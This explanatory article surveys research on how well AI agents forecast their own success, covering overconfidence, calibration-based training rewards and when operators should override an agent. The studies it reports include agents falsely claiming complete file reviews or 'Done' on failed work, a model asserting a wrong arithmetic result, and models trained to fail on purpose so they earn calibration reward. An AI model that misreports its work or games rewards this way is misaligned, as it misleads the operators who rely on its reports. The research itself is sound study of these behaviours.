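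One possible explanation is that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer, as in the earlier login example. In another task, which involved a web browser's dark-mode setting, the forecast before the work was 45% because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal option. The reviewer raised the forecast to 82% after reading a sensible-looking repair, but the repair failed.

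### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also ran a version of the final review in which the agent had to search for edge cases, gaps and ways the repair could fail before estimating its chance of success. For example, another failed repair added a single line meant to include a new identifier in a library catalogue's search results. The standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that a later function would drop the identifier.

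Overall, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of failed attempts that had been given a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. A review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

Any prompt that lowers an overconfident agent's estimates will improve its calibration, even if the agent learns nothing about the repair. The researchers found that this prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by 11 points on repairs that worked and 12 on repairs that didn't, so it had reduced confidence almost uniformly. The Platt scaling described earlier calibrated the agent far better, with an ECE of 0.01, so an operator with a record of the agent's past results would have had no reason to use the prompt.

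The results for the other two models look more promising. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence fell by 18 points on its bad repairs and 5 on its good ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8. Larger drops on bad repairs would make the prompt useful for choosing which repairs to inspect, but neither model's improvement in ranking was statistically significant. All three models' Brier scores were still worse than the base-rate forecaster's.

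Taking the lower of the forecasts an agent made before and after the work improved calibration over the final review alone. Taking the higher one made calibration worse but gave GPT-5.2-Codex its best AUROC, 0.68. An operator would therefore have to decide whether to read the number as a probability or use it to sort a queue.

### Do models favour their own work?

A model might overrate a repair because it recognises its own way of writing code. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 cases by having GPT and Gemini review each other's repairs.

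| Reviewer | Average forecast for GPT's repairs | Average forecast for Gemini's repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's repairs higher, by 19 points. Since GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, both reviewers may have been responding to a real difference in quality, or just to a more persuasive style. All four average ratings were far too high, so reviewers favouring their own repairs can't be the main cause of the overconfidence. Switching to a reviewer from another company therefore won't necessarily help the operator. GPT's AUROC on Gemini's repairs was only 0.39, though 25 cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

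Agreement among models was little better as a safeguard. Before starting work, all three models made the same forecast, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared forecasts were right.

### Forecasts with money at stake

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), the other main study, covers more models and also examines how they use their forecasts. It began with 1,140 short Python tasks that a model can solve in one reply. Each model had to give its chance of success as a percentage and nothing else, and the prompt included a warning that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate, though most still ranked the tasks better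 than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but the GPT and Llama families did not show this trend.

In the second experiment, the model played a contractor who could accept or decline programming tasks. It earned $1 for each accepted task it completed successfully and lost $1 for each one it failed. Each trial had nine tasks in a row, and the model could see its earlier decisions, results and profits. The prompt included an instruction to treat failure on an accepted task as a sign of overconfidence.

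The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and they adjusted this set slightly for two models released later. They ran 512 trials, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts were solvable. Accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, the same as declining all of them. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

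Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also learned to earn more. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour, and its profits stayed near zero. Every model's average forecast of its own success stayed above 50%, even after it had seen itself fail repeatedly.

Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, which let it use its existing ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. That ability didn't improve. In an invented example, five of ten contracts are solvable, and each win earns $1 while each loss costs $1. The model gives six contracts a 90% chance of success, four of which are solvable, and the other four a 70% chance, one of which is solvable. Accepting all ten brings five wins and five losses, for a profit of zero. Accepting only the six at 90% brings four wins and two losses, for a profit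 of $2 with the same forecasts.

### Sensible decisions from bad numbers

The poor results could be due to bad forecasts or bad decisions. If a contract succeeds with probability p, accepting it earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, dollars on average. A model that believes it has an 80% chance of success expects to make 60 cents, so accepting is the right decision given its forecast. If the real chance is 50%, it will only break even on average.

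Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model behaved as if it had a fixed threshold, accepting contracts above it and declining those below. The threshold could vary with how much the model had won or lost so far. This rule correctly described nearly all decisions. The researchers then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold p, a rational agent with winnings w should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

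p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u is the value the agent places on a given amount of money. If the threshold is 80%, and we set u(w) to 0 and u(w + 1) to 1, then u(w − 1) must be −4, so the agent acts as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as winning one is good. All the models were risk averse in this sense, and all preferred more money to less. Their decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so they earned less than they could have.

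That is encouraging because it suggests that better forecasts would lead to better decisions. I am cautious about this, though, because the models wrote the forecast and then the decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "90%" may write "yes" to stay consistent with that number. A high threshold could also mean that the model is discounting its own inflated forecasts, not that it is averse to risk. The analysis can't distinguish these explanations because it assumes that the stated percentage is what the model believes.

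Both experiments also prevented models from reasoning before they forecast, because a reasoning model could have solved the task first and then "predicted" the result. The results therefore measure quick judgements, which may differ from what an agent would conclude after studying a task.

### Does confidence become more accurate as the work proceeds?

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, agents' doubt about succeeding grew during an attempt almost regardless of how it was going, so an operator could not rely on growing doubt as a sign that a long task was going wrong.

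| Model | Average forecast at 25%, 50% and 75% of the attempt | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell during 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but the average for attempts that succeeded always stayed within five points of the average for those that failed. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful attempts and 38 points in failed ones, so an operator who stopped the attempts with the steepest falls would have stopped some that would have succeeded. GPT's calibration improved late in the run only because its average forecast had fallen towards its success rate.

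In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It gave a new forecast after each call and a final one after submitting its work.

The Claude Sonnet models became more confident and more overconfident as they worked, while only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence in attempts that would succeed, which at first improved how well they ranked attempts by their chance of success. Their confidence then slowly rose in attempts that would fail, and their ranking ended up worse than at the start. For several of them, the ranking recovered when they were asked to reflect on the submitted work. Most of the OpenAI models' rankings improved modestly during the attempts, and four of the ten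 models ranked attempts significantly better at the end than after the first step. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

| | Kaddour and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who forecasts | A separate agent on the same model | The agent doing the work |
| Tasks | 100 | 499 |
| Models | Three | Ten, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
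| Confidence during the work | Fell for all three | Rose for the Sonnet models, fell substantially only for GPT-4o |
| Effect on ranking | Better for Gemini, worse for Claude, flat for GPT | Better for most OpenAI models, better then worse for Sonnet |

The studies agree that agents are overconfident and that seeing more of an attempt doesn't reliably help them rank attempts by likelihood of success. They disagree about whether confidence rises or falls as the attempt proceeds. This may be because an outside observer marks down work for being unfinished, while the agent doing the work takes each completed step as progress. The difference could also come from the tasks, since SWE-bench Pro is the harder set, or from the models, since the studies had none in common.

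Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks and have stronger evidence than Kaddour and colleagues on changes during an attempt in how well confidence ranks successes above failures. Kaddour and colleagues had as few as 22 successes per model, which is enough to establish a 40-point gap in confidence but not a 0.05 difference in AUROC. Newer models have overtaken all the models in both studies, so the specific trends may no longer hold.

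Later work gives little reason to trust early warnings of failure. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked verbalized confidence, token probabilities and agreement among samples during long research tasks, and concluded that early uncertainty can't predict failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* adds that a score pooled over all steps can seem to show foresight when it partly reflects task difficulty and how far each run has progressed.

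### Models released since spring 2026

In the broadest test of current models, the models forecast a score instead of a probability. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. An agent had 4 to 18 hours and some example cases to test against. The evaluator then scored the result on hidden cases. For 21 of the tasks, each model also read the logs of its own runs and forecast the hidden scores.

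All fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, overestimated their own scores, with an average error of 21 points on a 100-point scale. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time, but did so in only 55% of runs. In 44% of runs, the score fell below the range.

Most of the error came from agents expecting their results on the example cases to carry over to the hidden ones. Scores fell by 18 points on average between the two, while the agents expected a fall of 5.5. In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up the interpreter for a programming language. It sped up the practice programs instead and measured its progress on those same programs. In about half of the runs, the agent named a risk that its work wouldn't generalise, but the forecasts in those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

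More checking didn't fix this. When Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on two tasks another hour and told the agents to validate every change against the examples, scores were 0.1 points lower than with a neutral instruction. The forecasts still helped in choosing among attempts. Picking the attempt with the best forecast out of eight gave 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given, compared with 50% for picking by score on the examples. The task set excluded anything frontier agents already did well, so agents may overestimate their success less on ordinary engineering work.

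The gap was much larger in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed problems that had already been solved or had faulty statements, leaving 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, and it solved nine of the 87, or 10.3%.

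| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. But they ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714, and trying only the 26 problems rated at 70% or higher would have found six of the nine solutions. The ranking result is based on only those nine successes, which weren't all independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

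The way the model chose the problems also exaggerates the gap. Even a forecaster whose errors balance out overall will look overconfident on its highest forecasts, because problems it overrated are more likely to be among them. It is hard to say how much of the 51-point gap this explains, since the model gave no forecasts for problems it thought it would probably fail.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, avoided this by using fixed sets of command-line tasks. They asked three models to forecast their chance of success from the task description alone, then had each model attempt each task 32 times. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models on these tasks, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set and 15 on the harder one. Two small 9-billion-parameter models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B, one of the small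 models, forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

On the easier set, GLM-5.2's Brier score was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 or better it would have got by forecasting its actual success rate, 72.8%, for every task. Its smaller gap therefore doesn't show that its forecasts were informative.

The main exception to overconfidence is Claude Opus 5. In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated how well their finished programs would do on hidden tests, and Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for some runs that scored below 50%. Strong results may explain part of Opus 5's underestimation, since a program that scores 99.5%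 leaves almost no room to overestimate. An operator who subtracted 20 points from every model's estimate would have made Opus 5's estimates less accurate.

A model's estimate of how much effort a task will take may predict its success better than its stated confidence does. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found this when models rated tasks on several dimensions, and the effort ratings were also less optimistic. Effort's advantage over confidence was somewhat smaller in larger models. Asking a model how good it is at a whole category of work seems less useful. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) found such ratings unreliable when GPT-4o and smaller models made predictions from tables of data.

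### Reports of finished work

Agents also describe what they have done, and operators may treat "done" as a report of 100% confidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared these descriptions with the agents' own records. Twelve models reviewed sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and reported how they had scoped the review. Each set fitted into the models' working memory. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

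Even by that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its report or didn't mention the missing files. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Runs that read every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
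| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. A language model did the classifying, and the tests covered only file reviews, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. Still, the tests show that a current agent can misreport facts in its own transcript, which it could check without forecasting anything.

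Developers now check their own models for false claims of success. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (published reports on a model's abilities and risks) for Anthropic's Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. These checks cover what a model claims to have done, so an operator can't use them to learn how often a plan rated at 80% succeeds.

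Agents that fail often claim success in other settings too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents doing tasks in simulated personal apps. Among designs that explicitly signal completion, the agent claimed success in 75.8% of failures. Language models that judged the same attempts from their transcripts had an AUROC of at most 0.54.

An agent's false claim is often close to the truth. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. Checking the tests would not have revealed this error.

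### Continuing with tasks beyond their ability

In the contract experiment, models had an explicit option to decline. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined what models do without being offered that option. It used Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and made them harder by increasing the set from three numbers to eight. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. After several attempts, it gave an expression that equals 0.6 and claimed it equals 0.3.

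With ordinary prompts, the five models in the July 2026 study almost never gave up at any level of difficulty. Telling them to say when they couldn't solve a puzzle helped only some of them, and on the hardest puzzles they continued more than 80% of the futile attempts. The most common failure was a plausible derivation with a subtle error, which is harder for an operator to spot than an agent repeating itself.

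Guan and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B more closely, using the prompt that invited it to give up. They counted a puzzle as within the model's ability if the model solved it in more than half of its attempts. The model answered puzzles beyond its ability in 20% of cases and gave up on ones it could usually solve in 3.4%. It made both errors more often as the puzzles got harder. Among puzzles beyond its ability, it gave up on nearly all of the easiest but only about 30% of the hardest. It also gave up on about 10% of the hard puzzles it could usually solve. Its attempts at puzzles beyond its ability were two to three times as long as its responses when it gave up, so a long attempt was not a sign of progress.

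These were open-weight models from 2025 doing arithmetic without tools or feedback. An agent that can run its code would at least see that 0.6 does not equal 0.3. Special training nearly eliminated the futile attempts in two smaller Qwen models, so the habit isn't inherent to language models. But this evidence doesn't support treating an agent's willingness to keep working as a sign that the task is feasible.

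## Can training make an agent's confidence more accurate?

Language models may have picked up the habit of attempting impossible puzzles from the way developers train and grade them. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and admitting doubt earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading keeps models overconfident. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, including the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for expressing doubt.

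"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With a threshold of 90%, an error loses 9 points. If the model is 95% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. If it is only 80% sure, its expected score is −1, so it should decline.

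This explains why a model answers when it should decline, but its stated confidence can be too high for a slightly different reason. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the model earns the same reward whatever confidence it states, so training doesn't correct an inflated number. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that training on correctness alone inherently produces overconfidence.

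The effect of training may also depend on which tools the agent uses. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools on questions it got wrong either way. Training it to use web search raised its average confidence in wrong answers from 86% to 97% on one set of factual questions. Training it to run code lowered it from 97% to 89% on a set of maths problems. One possible reason is that a search usually returns something plausible, whereas a faulty program often produces a visible error. However, some of the difference could be due to the subject, since the two tools were tested on different kinds of questions.

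### A reward for an honest number

Developers can instead make the reward depend on the stated confidence. Let c be that confidence, Y the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and p the true chance of success. The Brier reward is 1 − (c − Y)², which is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. As before, the expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when the agent states the true chance of success, c = p. The table shows this for a plan with a 30% chance of success and compares the Brier reward with one based on the absolute difference between c and Y.

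| Stated confidence | Expected value of 1 − (c − Y)² | Expected value of 1 − \|c − Y\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Penalizing the agent by the plain distance between its stated confidence and the outcome would instead train it to report 0% for any plan more likely to fail than succeed.

### Rescaling the number instead

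An operator with a record of past attempts can correct the agent's confidence scores without retraining it, as Kaddour and colleagues did with Platt scaling. But any correction curve that always rises keeps the plans in the same order, so it cannot improve AUROC.

A correction improves ranking only when it uses information besides the original confidence score. Zhang and colleagues built a calibrator that uses token probabilities from the whole run. They fitted it with a proper scoring loss, which is lowest in expectation when the stated confidence matches the true probability of success. Mammen and colleagues used the model's activations instead, and one of their two methods had the best Brier score in all nine settings they tested.

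Retraining could improve the ranking by teaching the agent to use information that its stated confidence does not currently reflect. It takes far more resources than fitting a curve and requires access to the model's weights, so for most proprietary agents only the developer can do it.

### Why the agent doesn't learn to fail on purpose

Rewarding an agent only for calibration can teach it to fail on purpose. An agent that deliberately fails and reports 0% confidence earns a perfect Brier reward of 1, while one that makes an honest attempt and accurately reports a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Brier reward alone, and it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

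Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a correct answer:

reward = Y − (c − Y)²

The agent still earns the most, on average, by stating its true chance of being right, p, because the added point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, c. When c = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the agent always does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Deliberate failure now earns 0, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns an average of 0.09.

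This argument doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalises a confident error without limit. When it is combined with one point for correctness, deliberate failure scores higher than an honest attempt unless the chance of success is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested both rewards on a guessing game with five options and very little evidence. The model trained with the Brier term guessed correctly 34.4% of the time, while the one trained with the logarithmic term learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence on nearly every question. But on a realistic question-answering task, the logarithmic version did not develop this behaviour.

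Xuan and colleagues point out that RLCR still gives an agent little incentive to keep trying on hard tasks, because an answer given with 0% confidence earns zero whether it is correct or wrong. Their alternative gives every correct answer at least one point and every wrong answer at most zero. It weights the calibration terms for correct and wrong answers separately, but the weights must be equal for the agent to earn the most on average by stating its true confidence. If the weight for correct answers were twice as large, an agent with a 30% chance of being correct would earn the most by stating 46%.

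### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer the questions so that the model would face real uncertainty. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer. The researchers tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC | ECE |
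|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier giving the confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness gave nearly all its HotpotQA answers a confidence of 90% or higher. Training lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, mainly because its accuracy rose towards its inflated confidence. On the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse.

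RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, though rescaling could have achieved part of this improvement. On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model rewarded only for correctness. If that model's confidence in every answer had been replaced with its 63% success rate, its Brier score would have been about 0.23 (0.63 × 0.37). Its token probabilities also ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. RLCR's advantage is clearer on the other tasks, where the AUROC of those token probabilities was only 0.60.

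The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model, which was also rewarded for calibration, had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

Researchers disagree about whether to train accuracy and calibration together. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* finds that the two goals push the model's weights in conflicting directions, and reports that optimising them separately improves calibration without reducing reasoning ability. Damani and colleagues tried one form of separation, applying the calibration reward only to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC was only 0.53. They started from a model already trained on correctness alone, which may have been a poor starting point,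 so the result doesn't rule out other ways of separating the goals. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the joint reward and adds the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

### Scoring every step against the final outcome

RLCR trains one confidence for one answer. An agent carrying out a plan needs a number at each step that predicts how the whole attempt will end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara, published in October 2026, trains for this directly:

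1. The agent attempts the same task six times. With every action, it states its confidence that the attempt will eventually succeed.
2. The environment marks each attempt as a success or failure, and every step in the attempt receives that mark.
3. Each step's confidence earns the Brier reward against the mark, with small bonuses for correct formatting and for keeping the numbers spread out.
4. Training compares each step's outcome and reward with the averages for the group, and makes the better outputs more likely.

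Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B offline, on recorded attempts by the untrained model. The tasks came from ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). The table shows AUROC for predicting a held-out attempt's outcome from a single step.

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length only | Trained confidence with both removed |
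|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

A formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the agent's latest output (fourth column) beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments, which makes the improvement from training less impressive than it looks. Successful attempts end when the goal is reached, while failing ones tend to drag on, so a late step usually belongs to a failure. An operator can already see the step count and doesn't need the agent to restate it as a confidence score.

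To test whether the confidence reflected anything besides step number and output length, Hathidara predicted each step's confidence from those two factors, then ranked the steps by how far the actual confidence was above or below the prediction. For example, a step with 40% confidence scores +10 points if the prediction was 30%. After training, this difference still predicted success (last column). Before training, it had been close to useless, with AUROCs of 0.534, 0.479 and 0.509, so the agent did learn something beyond step number and output length.

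Even so, a simpler signal, the untrained model's token entropy, was about as good as the trained confidence. With the effects of step number and output length removed in the same way, its AUROC was 0.707 on ALFWorld (better than the trained confidence), 0.586 on TextWorld (worse) and 0.810 on WebShop (equal). An operator who could read token probabilities might not have needed the training. Training also damaged this signal, lowering its AUROC to 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop by the end.

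The WebShop figures are the least certain because they rest on only about 20 successful steps. In further WebShop tests, six calibration rewards gave similar AUROCs, between 0.820 and 0.882. One of the six was the plain-distance reward, which encourages extreme numbers, but AUROC measures only ranking, so it wouldn't reveal the harm that reward does to calibration. The training algorithm mattered much more than the reward. When both used the same reward, the main algorithm reached 0.613 and 0.676 in two runs, while a closely related one reached 0.801 and 0.876.

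### Live runs

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward, and tested it on 128 new tasks. Expected calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed the task in about 20% of its attempts.

Most of that fall came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts run longer. Training lowered average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054. Assigning every step the base rate as its confidence would have produced scores in the same range.

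One of the bonuses also worked against calibration. It rewarded confidence near 50%, which stopped the agent from reporting 0% for everything. With this bonus added to the Brier reward, the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting about 18% when the true chance is 5.7%. This may be why the two versions with the bonus reported an average confidence of 16%, while the two without it averaged about 8%.

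The first three steps provide better evidence that the agent learned to tell promising attempts from unpromising ones, because the step number barely predicts the outcome there. On these steps, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for an agent trained only to format its confidence correctly. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

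### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent's confidence can have a good AUROC even if it reflects only how hard each task is, and not how a particular attempt is going. Suppose an agent tries an easy task ten times and succeeds eight times, then tries a hard one ten times and succeeds twice. If it gives every easy attempt 80% confidence and every hard attempt 20%, its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.80. But within each task, successes and failures get the same number, so the AUROC is 0.5. These forecasts could help an operator decide which task to do personally, but not which of the agent's attempts to stop.

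Hathidara measured the two abilities separately in the first three steps of the live ALFWorld runs. When he gave every step its task's average confidence, AUROC rose from 0.825 before training to between 0.848 and 0.897 after it, but the gain was statistically significant for only one of the four trained versions. When he compared attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it. None of the four met the standard for improvement he had set in advance. Only 15 to 20 tasks in each test had both successes and failures, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

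The biggest change was that the agent recognised hard tasks earlier. In a check on 64 tasks, with random word choice switched off, the untrained agent gave exactly 50% at the first step every time. After training, its first confidence already ranked the tasks to some extent, before the environment had responded to any action. The training method encourages this because, if all six attempts at a task fail, it pushes the agent's confidence for that task towards zero at every step, including the first.

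The practical gain was smaller than this suggests. When Hathidara kept only the half of tasks with the highest average early confidence, 36.2% of attempts at them succeeded before training and between 34.9% and 36.2% after it.

TextWorld gave a more hopeful result. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. Both gains were statistically significant, but they disappeared over the full run. An agent trained only on formatting did about as well over the first three steps, so Hathidara does not attribute the improvement to the calibration reward.

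### Small models, clean labels and new tasks

These experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind leading agents. The largest model's AUROC rose by 0.032 in ALFWorld, which could be due to chance. When Damani and colleagues applied RLCR to the newer Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.34 to 0.23. Larger models may have more useful information to report, but none of these results shows that they would learn to report it.

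The simulated environments also label success automatically, which is rarely possible in real work. If the labels are wrong, the agent learns to predict the label rather than its actual success. Suppose the booking agent moves the right flight 60% of the time, and an automatic checker passes every correct booking and a quarter of the wrong ones. The checker passes 70% of attempts, so the agent earns the highest reward by stating 70%, and its calibration looks perfect in every test that uses the same checker. Damani and colleagues limited their maths training to problems with numerical answers because marking errors can make training unstable. The case for the Brier reward also assumes that nothing else in the agent's training rewards a misleading confidence figure.

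Calibration transfers only partly to new tasks. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other six datasets, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. An operator moving a retrained agent to new work would therefore need results from that work to check the agent's confidence scores, and perhaps to rescale them. One new set of tasks may not be enough for this check. The model trained only on correctness gave high confidence to everything, so it appeared well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where all the models were right about 90% of the time.

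## At what confidence should an operator override the agent?

The right cut-off depends on how likely the operator is to succeed if they take over, the benefits of success, the harm from failure, and the time, effort or money that taking over would require. Even if the agent's estimate is accurate, a 60% chance of success may be good enough when the operator would do no better, but too low when they would almost certainly succeed.

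### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the agent's chance of success and h the operator's. Let V be the gain from success, L the loss from failure and k the cost of taking over, such as the operator's time, all in the same units. On average:

- letting the agent continue is worth pV − (1 − p)L
- taking over is worth hV − (1 − h)L − k

Taking over is worth more when p(V + L) is less than h(V + L) − k. Dividing by V + L gives the rule. The operator should override when

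p < h − k/(V + L)

The operator should override only when their chance of success, h, exceeds the agent's by more than a margin of k/(V + L), where k is the burden of taking over. If k were zero, the job would go to whoever was more likely to succeed. With h = 0.7, V = 1, L = 4 and k = 0.5, the margin is 0.5/5 = 0.1, so the operator should override when the agent's confidence is below 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

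| Agent's chance of success | Value of letting it run | Value of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | −0.35 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 35% | −2.25 | −1.00 |

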